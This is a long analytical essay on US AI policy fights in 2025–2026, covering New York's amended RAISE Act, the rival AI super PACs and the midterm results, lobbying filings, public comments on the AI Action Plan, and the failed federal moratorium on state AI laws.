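TechRepublic's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025) reported opponents' argument that the bill would slow innovation and fragment national policy. The opponents did not get a veto, but they achieved much of what they wanted from one, because the amended Act requires little of large developers that California did not already require. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the scope of the two laws as identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's.

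Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable complaint about "unreasonable risk", which a court would have had to interpret after the fact with little precedent, although courts routinely decide what counts as reasonable care for surgeons and carmakers. A lack of specificity also hardly explains why the penalties fell by 90 percent. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the likelier reason, that the lower figures bring New York closer to California. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's sales.

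Because the threshold changed from computing costs to revenue, a company that has trained a very powerful model but not yet sold much now avoids the heavier duties. It would have been a "large developer" under the June 2025 version. Revenue is easier for a regulator to check, but it is an odd test because the danger comes from the model.

The legislators did keep some things. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is much stricter than California's, which is 15 days for most incidents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The new office gives the state dedicated staff to administer the law. The lower death threshold is, on paper, an improvement.

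The ban on release disappeared, and no rival concern, such as copyright or bias, gained from the cuts. Negotiation over how much to ask of AI developers weakened the protection against catastrophe, and keeping the word "responsible" in the title did not prevent this. One sentence in the new text could pass for a definition of the word. It says that collective safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. But that sentence is in a statement of the legislature's intent, and the new text omits the duty that came closest to enforcing it.

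### Two networks of super PACs

In August 2025, two months after the Act passed, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws such as the RAISE Act.

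Public First started a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave its $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit side of that network, which opposes federal efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Anthropic stipulated that the money could not go to elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That restriction has some effect, but the gift still frees more of the group's other money for campaigns. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

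Neither network campaigns under the word "responsible". Each has one arm for each party. Leading the Future uses Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, while Public First uses Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Voters could not tell from these names that the money came from a fight about AI. Critics who think ARI's name conceals its donors' interests have stronger grounds to object to these networks. Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, and Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

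Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told NPR that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That is hard to deny, but the competition is partly about policy. Safety advocates also disagree about how closely to align with a friendly company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe a debate over whether to persuade all developers to stop advancing AI or ensure that those considered "the most responsible" are in the lead. For advocates who take the second view, the label "responsible" becomes a reason to help one company against its rivals.

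### The primary that Bores lost

Bores, the Act's sponsor in the Assembly, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary of 23 June 2026, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes other pro-safety groups and gets $27 million. By either count, the primary was by far the biggest AI contest of the year. Outside groups of every kind spent over $40 million on the race, making it the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

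Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state Assembly member, who won 39 percent of the vote. On election night Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

Leading the Future can say that it targeted Bores and he lost, but his loss is not clearly a defeat for the RAISE Act. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation, so neither of the two leading candidates wanted to leave AI companies alone. Lasher was also the favourite, with $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

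Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that this kind of spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to know that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target, and Public First wants them to know that they will have support. The outcome was also unclear as a signal. A politician could conclude that sponsoring an AI law attracts $8 million in attack ads, or $15 million in praise, or that neither decides the race. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

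### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, so nearly 30 percent of the money went to that one primary. The two main networks spent a combined $50.7 million in the primaries. Leading the Future then became cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

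Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In South Carolina, American Mission and a pro-data-centre group had spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who had called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

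But the closer races do not divide neatly between the two networks. The table combines Sataua's results with those in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **South Carolina, Senate** | For Darline Graham (R) | | Annie Andrews (D) |
| **Montana, 1st District** | For Aaron Flint (R) | | Sam Forstag (D) |
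| **North Carolina, 1st District** | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary | | Don Davis (D) |
| **Florida, 25th District** | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | For Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| **Alabama, 2nd District** | | For Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| **Colorado, 8th District** | | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| **Nebraska, Senate** | | For Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | Pete Ricketts (R) |

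The Democrat won every race in the table that had a Democratic candidate, and party explains the results much better than AI policy does. Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, backed Republicans in Florida and Alabama, and both lost. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, backed the Democrat who won in Florida, the only race where both networks took sides in the general election.

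Win rates can also mislead because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, super PACs like to give small sums to candidates who are certain to win, which rewards friends and produces an impressive record. The cryptocurrency network Fairshake won all 74 races in which it backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The same caution should apply to groups that want more regulation. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports candidates who favour AI and data-centre rules, won all six races it spent in, but that record means little without knowing how close those races were.

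### What the results show about voters and labels

Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about AI. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, reported that AI came last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In another poll, which Hiscott and Hendrycks cite, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though corruption and the cost of living ranked higher. Both results can be right, because a person who is asked what drove their vote will mention the cost of living, while a person who is asked about each issue in turn can call several of them major. Blue Rose Research, with more than 6,000 respondents, placed AI 29th of 39 issues, though no issue had risen faster.

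Buchanan's respondents wanted Democrats to crack down on AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. So AI had become another unpopular industry, but few people were voting because of it.

Local ballot measures are better evidence about AI, because no party label appeared beside the question. On 3 November the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 such contests, and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas. But those voters were opposing buildings near their homes. They complained about electricity bills, water and the environment, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". Some may also have been afraid of AI itself, which Persily thinks influenced how people saw the buildings, but the results don't show how many voters feared extinction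 and how many feared higher electricity bills.

Candidates' choice of words is also informative, since campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats and their allies used "tech accountability" messages, compared with only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and drew its category broadly, but some generous counting would not explain so large a rise. The most common theme tied Big Tech and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Warnings about AI's dangers were rarer. "Responsible AI" is not among the themes listed.

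After the election, several groups claimed the result in different terms. Public First's statement was about regulation, and Tech Oversight's category was accountability. Kleinman (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, used the label "pro-human" in *The pro-human movement is winning*. The election cannot show whether "responsible", "pro-human" or "accountable" wins more support, because none of these words was on the ballot and the parties, candidates and grocery prices all varied at once. Testing that would require offering the same policy under different names to similar people.

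The legislators who won may still matter a great deal for catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concedes that AI did not decide most votes but expects Congress to pass a strong law on frontier models in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems. The Democrats will need fewer Republican votes in the Senate, and members of both parties have less reason to fear Leading the Future's money. The forecast depends on President Trump signing the bill, which would give federal law a stronger check on dangerous models than the one Hochul removed from the RAISE Act.

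## All four in the public record: lobbying filings and the AI Action Plan comments

Election spending shows which candidates a group supports, but lobbying filings and public comments give a better view of what it wants from officials already in office. Organisations that lobby the federal government must file a report every quarter. In early 2025 the White House also invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and published 10,068 of them. All four coalitions are represented in the comments, but the four filings compared below come only from copyright holders, AI companies and safety advocates, so this section takes the civil-liberties groups' demands from their comments.

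### What a lobbying filing discloses

An organisation that lobbies through its own staff reports how much it spent, and a lobbying firm reports how much each client paid it. For each general area, such as defence or copyright, the filer lists the specific issues and bills, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names and former government posts. It also has to report any foreign interests and any convictions of its lobbyists for crimes such as bribery or fraud.

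Lobbying filings leave out a great deal. Filers need not state whether they support or oppose a bill, which legislators their lobbyists met, or how much they spent on each issue. The form has no place for advertising, such as the publishers' campaign, or for donations to super PACs. Advice on messaging can also go unreported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives the example of TurbineOne, an AI defence company that consults the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners, which does not disclose the fees because it has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Even the spending totals are not strictly comparable, because filers choose among three accounting methods, one based on the lobbying law and two on definitions in the tax code.

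### Four filings compared

Researchers can code a filing by how the filer describes its work on AI, which bills it names and how much it spent.

The News Media Alliance (2025) reported $380,000 in lobbying expenses for the first quarter of 2025, which ended a week before its "Support Responsible AI" ads began. It had just told the White House that it favoured "responsible AI development", but it did not use the word "responsible" in the filing. AI came up in six of the eleven issue areas it listed. The others included postal rates, tariffs on newsprint and the tax treatment of advertising, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $380,000 went on AI. The Alliance named four AI bills, on copyright disclosure, the transparency of AI models, deepfakes and subpoenas for training data. The last is the TRAIN Act, whose full title contains "Responsibility", but the Alliance used the short title.

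The Alliance wrote that it would "advocate for the passage" of a bill to protect reporters from state spying. On AI it wrote only that it would "educate policymakers", although it plainly had views on the subject.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), or ARI, spent $230,000 on lobbying in the third quarter of 2024. It described its subject broadly, as the "responsible governance" of AI and other emerging technologies. The only bills it named were the annual spending bills for the Commerce and Justice departments, which matter to safety advocates because the government's AI Safety Institute was part of the Commerce Department.

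Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the second quarter of 2026, is much longer and lists more than a dozen bills on subjects such as chip exports, children's safety, jobs and military AI. "Responsible" occurs only in the title of the Coons–Reed bill on military AI. Next to that bill, Anthropic wrote "matters related to Artificial Intelligence". The entry doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted the bill to pass or preferred Gillibrand's stricter one, listed next. Anthropic mentioned neither catastrophic risk nor its own Responsible Scaling Policy, though both could come under "Artificial Intelligence Oversight". It also lobbied on Pentagon procurement without listing the Pentagon among the departments it contacted. The company spent nearly $2 million in the quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

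The fourth filer, the AI Policy Network, is a nonprofit that lobbies for the government to prepare for very powerful AI. It is the bluntest of the four. In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the same quarter as Anthropic's, it named "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Jeffrey Starr, who signed the report, writes in a fundraising appeal, *Support the AI Policy Network for AGI preparedness lobbying*, that much of the group's focus is on "reducing the risk of humanity losing control" to AI systems. The group named bills on risk evaluation, whistleblowers, incident reporting and chip exports, and asked for federal money for research on aligning and controlling AI.

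Despite this language, the AI Policy Network hired well-connected lobbyists. Its seven lobbyists include two former congressmen, a former aide to Nancy Pelosi and a former aide to the Republican congressman Pat Fallon. One of the former congressmen, Chris Stewart, also lobbies for the group through an outside firm, Skyline Capitol, whose *Lobbying Registration* (2025) contains the same phrase about superintelligence. Another lobbying client similarly promised, in a registration listed by ProPublica, to support legislation against "catastrophic risks" from advanced AI. According to Legis1, a commercial site that tracks lobbying, the AI Policy Network spent $349,000 in the first three quarters of 2025.

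| | News Media Alliance | ARI | Anthropic | AI Policy Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quarter** | First, 2025 | Third, 2024 | Second, 2026 | Second, 2026 |
| **Description of AI work** | Copyright, competition, transparency | "Responsible governance" | Many topics, including export controls, cybersecurity and oversight | "Uncontrolled superintelligence" and national security |
| **Use of "responsible"** | None | In the main description | Only in the title of a bill | None |
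| **Bills named** | Copyright disclosure, model transparency, deepfakes, TRAIN Act | Annual spending bills | Military AI, chip exports, children's safety, jobs | Risk evaluation, whistleblowers, incident reporting, chip exports |
| **Spending on all issues** | $380,000 | $230,000 | Nearly $2 million | $349,000 over three quarters of 2025 |

These four filings come from three different years and were picked because they differ, so they can't show how common any of this wording is. They do show that an organisation can campaign under the word "responsible" and leave it out when it reports to Congress. That makes sense if organisations use the word to persuade, since people don't read lobbying reports to be persuaded. ARI is the exception, but the word is in its name, and it had few bills to list.

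The sample also cannot show crowding out, because it has only one quarter from each organisation. Searching every filing for keywords would help only partly, because a search for "superintelligence" or "catastrophic" would find the AI Policy Network but miss Anthropic, which spent more than five times as much in three months as the Network had in nine. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, warn of the same problem with data centres, because some companies that lobby about them probably write only "energy infrastructure" in their filings.

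### How much AI lobbying costs

According to Bloomberg Government, lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. The figure overstates AI work because it can include fees for other subjects covered in the same client's filing, and because the search terms included "smart glasses" and "self-driving". But it leaves out spending by organisations that file for themselves, as all four in the table did.

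Oprysko (2026) reports more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the supposed record for the fourth quarter. The first-quarter and fourth-quarter figures were therefore counted differently, although both come from Bloomberg Government, and it would be a mistake to add them together or calculate growth from one to the other.

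Company totals are more reliable, but they cover every issue a company lobbies on. Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Axios reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, its highest quarterly total so far. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025.

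Counting people avoids the problem of dividing up fees. Tanglis and O'Grady found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 percent in 2022. Because one lobbyist may work for many clients, they also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, and found 6,110 in 2025, up from 1,672 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of the pairings. The other 18 percent involved non-corporate clients such as unions, universities and advocacy groups, including those focused on civil liberties and safety.

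Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Their counts can't establish that. Congress also did not regulate AI between 2020 and 2022, when the number of AI lobbyists was flat.

Corporate lobbying money also comes from more than one side. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, about as much as the chipmaker Nvidia, and a songwriters' body paid more than Anthropic or Apple. Copyright holders can therefore afford to lobby on roughly the scale of an AI company, but the AI Policy Network cannot. Mitch Glazier, who runs the recording association, told Bloomberg Government that, from his members' point of view, the administration's position on copyright had gone through "a grand evolution" between May and December.

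### Ten thousand comments

On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and on 6 February the government asked for suggestions. According to *Comments Received in Response to*, from NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies, the request sought actions that would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and stop needlessly burdensome requirements from hampering companies, so anyone who wanted new rules had to start by disputing its premise.

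The comment period closed on 15 March, three weeks before the publishers' ads appeared, so the ads cannot have prompted the comments. When it published them, the White House (2025) wrote that the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI". Most of the writers were interested because they were alarmed.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy, used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 comments for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of the comments, or 93 percent. More than 90 percent of these were extremely short, had little substance and were negative in tone. Around 95 percent of individuals' comments related to copyright, often to its effects on artists. These roughly 8,850 comments made up 88 percent of all submissions.

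Some of these letters were probably adapted from a template. The office had removed duplicates before it published the comments, but that would not catch copies with a few words changed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a later study of public comments on AI, prints two almost identical letters, one from an animator and one from a small-business owner. Both writers object to the "special carve outs in copyright law" that OpenAI and Google had requested. A shared template means somebody organised the writers, but it doesn't make their complaint insincere.

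The pattern is older than the Action Plan. When the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for comments on AI accountability in 2023, individuals wrote far more about lost jobs and copyright than about discrimination or uncontrollable systems. Imbue, an AI company that analysed the comments, called this "a curious contrast to the priorities of many AI experts". People who have already lost work to AI have a stronger reason to write in than people who fear something that has not happened, so the comments are a poor measure of what the wider public worries about.

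### What the organisations recommended

IFP picked out 721 comments from organisations as the most likely to contain serious policy ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. It sorted the recommendations into 20 topics, with some recommendations under more than one:

| Topic | Recommendations | Share of all 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure** | 1,129 | 24% |
| **Security** | 721 | 15% |
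| **Talent and education** | 662 | 14% |
| **Evidence of risks** | 605 | 13% |
| **Government procurement** | 476 | 10% |
| **Basic science** | 462 | 10% |
| **Export controls** | 194 | 4% |
| **Open-source AI** | 156 | 3% |

The three most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. IFP published detailed counts mainly for the topics it works on, so the table has no figure for copyright or civil rights.

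None of the topics corresponds to catastrophic risk. The nearest is "evidence of risks", which includes testing by frontier developers or outside auditors, incident reporting, research into how models work, and funding for the AI Safety Institute. An organisation could want all of these because it worried about faulty medical software, so the 13 percent is closer to an upper limit on concern about catastrophic risk than an estimate of it. However, some of the security recommendations, such as protecting model weights from theft, address the same danger. IFP also found that frontier AI developers tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

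### Whose position is "responsible AI"?

In *The People Have Spoken*, Harvard researchers Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) studied the views of AI governance expressed in the comments. They read 45 comments closely and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash classify the full set. The model assigned each comment up to two of six "worldviews" and discarded 485 as off-topic, unserious or too vague, including one that clearly opposed AI, saying it "has no place in the future of America".

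The six worldviews include "Responsible AI Advocate" and "Safety Advocate". The researchers told the model that responsible AI means developing AI ethically, with an emphasis on fairness, accountability, inclusivity and transparency, while safety means preventing long-term and catastrophic harm. Their method therefore assumes a distinction that groups like ARI try to blur. Their examples of responsible AI advocates are mostly established suppliers of business technology, such as Microsoft, IBM and Intel, which favour documentation, voluntary standards and rules in proportion to risk. IBM, for instance, asked for voluntary impact assessments instead of mandatory outside audits. (Carvão is a former IBM executive.)

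The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted nearly the opposite, legally enforceable audits for bias, citing wrongful arrests, refused loans and lost jobs. Carvão and colleagues put it under "Public Interest AI", along with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which asked for public comment before agencies buy AI for policing and surveillance. The Center for Democracy and Technology is harder to place. It supported voluntary federal standards, as the companies did, but also wanted "regulatory and non-regulatory" steps to make private firms respect individual rights, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy*.

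Two features of the coding limit what it can show about the coalitions. First, the researchers told the model to prefer "Public Interest AI" for comments about consent or fairness to creators, so artists who wanted payment share a category with civil-rights groups that wanted audits. Second, their "Civil Society" group of 9,318 comments includes individuals as well as PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase, so any chart of civil society's views mostly shows what artists and other letter-writers thought. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. In a trial, Gemini and an OpenAI model agreed on the worldview about 85 percent of the time, and the researchers then refined their instructions.

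In a close reading of the industry's comments, Carvão and colleagues found that advocacy for safety was largely absent, with Anthropic as the notable exception. Anthropic wrote that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers like itself "should be required to test" for them. It also wanted the government to keep the AI Safety Institute. IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* reports that OpenAI instead proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the government, and contrasts OpenAI with the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group focused on catastrophic risks.

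A keyword search alone could easily mislead. A Harvard group warned of an "existential challenge", meaning AI that manipulates voters. Johnson & Johnson, PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase all wrote about using AI responsibly, but none meant paying authors or preventing models from escaping. Johnson & Johnson and the software company ServiceNow used the same phrase to ask for "voluntary—rather than compulsory" standards.

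### Who brought evidence

Tran and colleagues instead studied how much evidence the commenters offered. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, including comments published by the office that handled the Action Plan. They dropped attachments shorter than two pages, near-identical letters and supplementary files, which left 2,664 comments. This must have removed most of the artists' letters. They then used an AI model to extract the citations and checked its work against 101 comments they had annotated by hand.

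A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while one of the same length from a civil-society group or a university had more than nine. Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate and civil-society groups at more than three times the rate. Trade associations cited far more law and government material than individual companies did, which suggests that companies leave the formal argument to their associations.

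At least in public comments, businesses supplied less technical information than most others, which is awkward for companies that ask for "evidence-based" policy. It also counts against one theory of regulatory capture, in which industry overwhelms officials with such information. Businesses may not need to do so, since the lobbying totals suggest they have other ways to reach officials.

Organisations of every kind also cite themselves. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55 percent of all self-citations, and 13 of them were civil-society groups and 10 were businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not yet passed peer review.

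Tran and colleagues go too far when they call civil-society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the choices open to officials, on the grounds that those groups drew on all kinds of sources. The researchers did not examine what the citations were for, and a group can cite forty sources that all support its own position. They also have no separate result for the Action Plan, and do not know whether the evidence influenced anybody. They cite earlier work on 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies must consider comments before they issue a rule, but the White House had no such duty for the Action Plan because the plan was not a rule.

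### What the plan took up

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. The 28-page document had no legal force, but the three executive orders that accompanied it did bind agencies. IAPP, the professional association for people who work on privacy, compared the plan with the 755 comments from organisations. Its analysts looked for common themes and did not count recommendations, so their comparison is a matter of judgement.

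They found that the plan matched the comments on worker training and AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It went further than the comments on export controls, military AI and "woke AI", which only a few organisations had raised. It also told agencies to consider whether a state's AI rules might undermine federal funding before awarding money there. It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

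| | Individuals' comments | Organisations' comments | The plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copyright** | About 95 percent | With data, one of the three most common topics | Not mentioned |
| **Privacy and civil rights** | No published count | A focus of advocacy groups, with frequent calls for a privacy law | No privacy law, and references to diversity, equity and inclusion to come out of the federal risk framework |
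| **Catastrophic risk** | No published count | At most part of the 13 percent on evidence of risks | No duties for developers, but research on controlling AI and support for testing |

The plan contained nothing on the subject of nearly all the public's letters, and Trump's remarks on that subject at the launch mostly favoured the AI companies. The plan did a little more on catastrophic risk. IAPP describes its support for research and testing as "slight nods" towards guardrails. The plan also called for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which could make it harder to build a biological weapon.

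This consultation does not support the idea that copyright crowds out catastrophic risk, since the plan included catastrophic risk even though the office received about 8,850 letters about copyright. An office can receive many letters from illustrators and still read all of Anthropic's submission, especially when the letters are short and an AI model can sort them. The letters may have had some effect that the plan does not record, because the White House left out the copyright exemption that OpenAI and Google wanted. But, as with the publishers' ads, other groups were pressing for the same result.

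The administration's priorities explain the plan better than the comments do. The administration had asked how to keep America dominant, and the plan included safety measures where they served that goal. Anthropic had cited national security in asking for testing, stronger laboratory security and export controls, and the plan contained versions of all three. The Leadership Conference had argued that AI could not deliver what the government wanted unless it was trustworthy, safe and fair, and Microsoft made a similar argument about trust. But Microsoft asked for voluntary standards, which were easier for this White House to accept than compulsory audits for bias.

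## The fight over federal limits on state AI laws, 2025–2026

The AI Action Plan's passage on state AI rules was milder than what Republicans in Congress had just tried. Under the US Constitution, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing nearly all their AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal rules.

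### The ten-year moratorium

The ban, soon known as the moratorium, covered any state or local law "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI, according to a letter to senators from The Leadership Conference. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea a year earlier, Cheddar reports. Industry lobbyists had pushed it for months, arguing that conflicting state laws would stifle innovation. Republicans put it in the budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. It got through the House partly because few people had noticed it. Woolf writes in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

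Senate rules bar budget bills from including provisions that are mainly about something else. So Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned the ban into a funding condition. A state would have had to suspend its AI laws to stay eligible for additional federal broadband grants, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

### Who opposed it, and why

Child-safety groups organised early against the moratorium. On 21 May, Common Sense Media (2025) and three partners announced a coalition of 77 organisations opposed to it. One partner, Encode, also campaigns on catastrophic risk. In Texas, the Republican state senator Angela Paxton saw that the moratorium would undo a child-protection law the legislature had just passed, and that legislators would not meet again for two years.

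Performers had their own law to defend, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 (Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security), which makes people liable if they use AI to imitate somebody's voice or likeness without permission. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee and longtime advocate for Nashville's musicians, feared that the moratorium would block it. Cruz replied that the text "does not impact in any way the Elvis Act", and Lindsey Graham, another Republican, tried to find a compromise between them, according to Privacy Daily (2025).

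The Leadership Conference and more than 50 other civil-rights groups, including the NAACP, warned senators that the ban would end state efforts to deal with algorithmic discrimination, according to Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025).

Few opponents mentioned catastrophic risk. ARI and Encode signed the broadest letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), along with more than 140 organisations, from teachers' unions to Greenpeace. The signatories described themselves as committed to "fostering responsible innovation". They wrote about chatbots that held sexual conversations with minors, biased medical decisions and deepfakes, and mentioned biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure only at the end of a long sentence about possible abuses.

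Many Republicans in state government were also opposed. Inside Privacy reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed Cruz's version. The governors wrote that they supported President Trump's vision of American dominance in AI but not a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

### Blackburn's deal with Cruz

By late June Blackburn was offering a compromise, a two-year pause that would have exempted existing state AI laws such as the ELVIS Act, along with civil liability and children's online safety, according to Axios (2025). It would not have protected state laws on frontier models, because neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act had been signed yet.

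On 29 June Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium with exemptions for state laws protecting children online and people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act, Politico reported. But the exemptions protected only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Laws written to restrict AI burden it by design, so companies could have challenged almost any of them in court.

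The Institute for Law & AI published an analysis of this wording on Sunday night, and advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders the next day. ARI warned that "even the ELVIS Act" was still at risk, in a statement included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. ARI worries about models escaping control, but here it argued on behalf of singers and children, which was sensible because Blackburn had promised to protect them.

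Populist Republicans were also pressing Blackburn. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called her office. On Monday night she withdrew from the deal, saying its wording could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins in an amendment to remove the moratorium, which passed 99–1 early on 1 July.

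### Would a narrower ban have passed?

That vote kept frontier-model laws possible, and California and New York enacted theirs within six months. But hardly any senator had argued for such laws. The newsletter Transformer, in *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, credited Encode, ARI and the Institute for Law & AI with much of the work but called the result a victory for "anti-tech groups". Blackburn was ready to compromise as long as she believed that children and creators were safe. Transformer argued that a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

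The lopsided vote does not help settle this, because Cruz voted to strike his own provision once he saw that he had lost, as MeriTalk reports. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Blackburn may not have been decisive. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike, Cruz could lose three Republicans and still keep the provision. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, and Collins would have made four. Some of them might have accepted the five-year version, but Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network told Woolf that everyone eventually "sort of realised that the votes weren't there".

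There are other explanations for the Republican rebellion. Thierer, who wanted the moratorium, blamed Republicans' hostility to Big Tech. Greene and the governors cited states' rights. According to Axios (2025), some senators objected that the moratorium put popular broadband grants at risk. They would not have had that objection if Cruz had not needed to attach the moratorium to funding.

None of these explanations involves catastrophic risk, so Transformer was right that the frontier laws survived because of other people's arguments. But the explanations have different implications for a narrower ban. A senator who believes in states' rights should defend a New York law on biological weapons as readily as a Tennessee law protecting singers, while one who cares about singers has no particular reason to defend the New York law.

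Senator Marsha Blackburn belongs in the second group. She said at the time that states should be free to act only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", and she later drafted some. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from her office proposed to override state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, as well as most state laws on digital replicas, the subject of the ELVIS Act.

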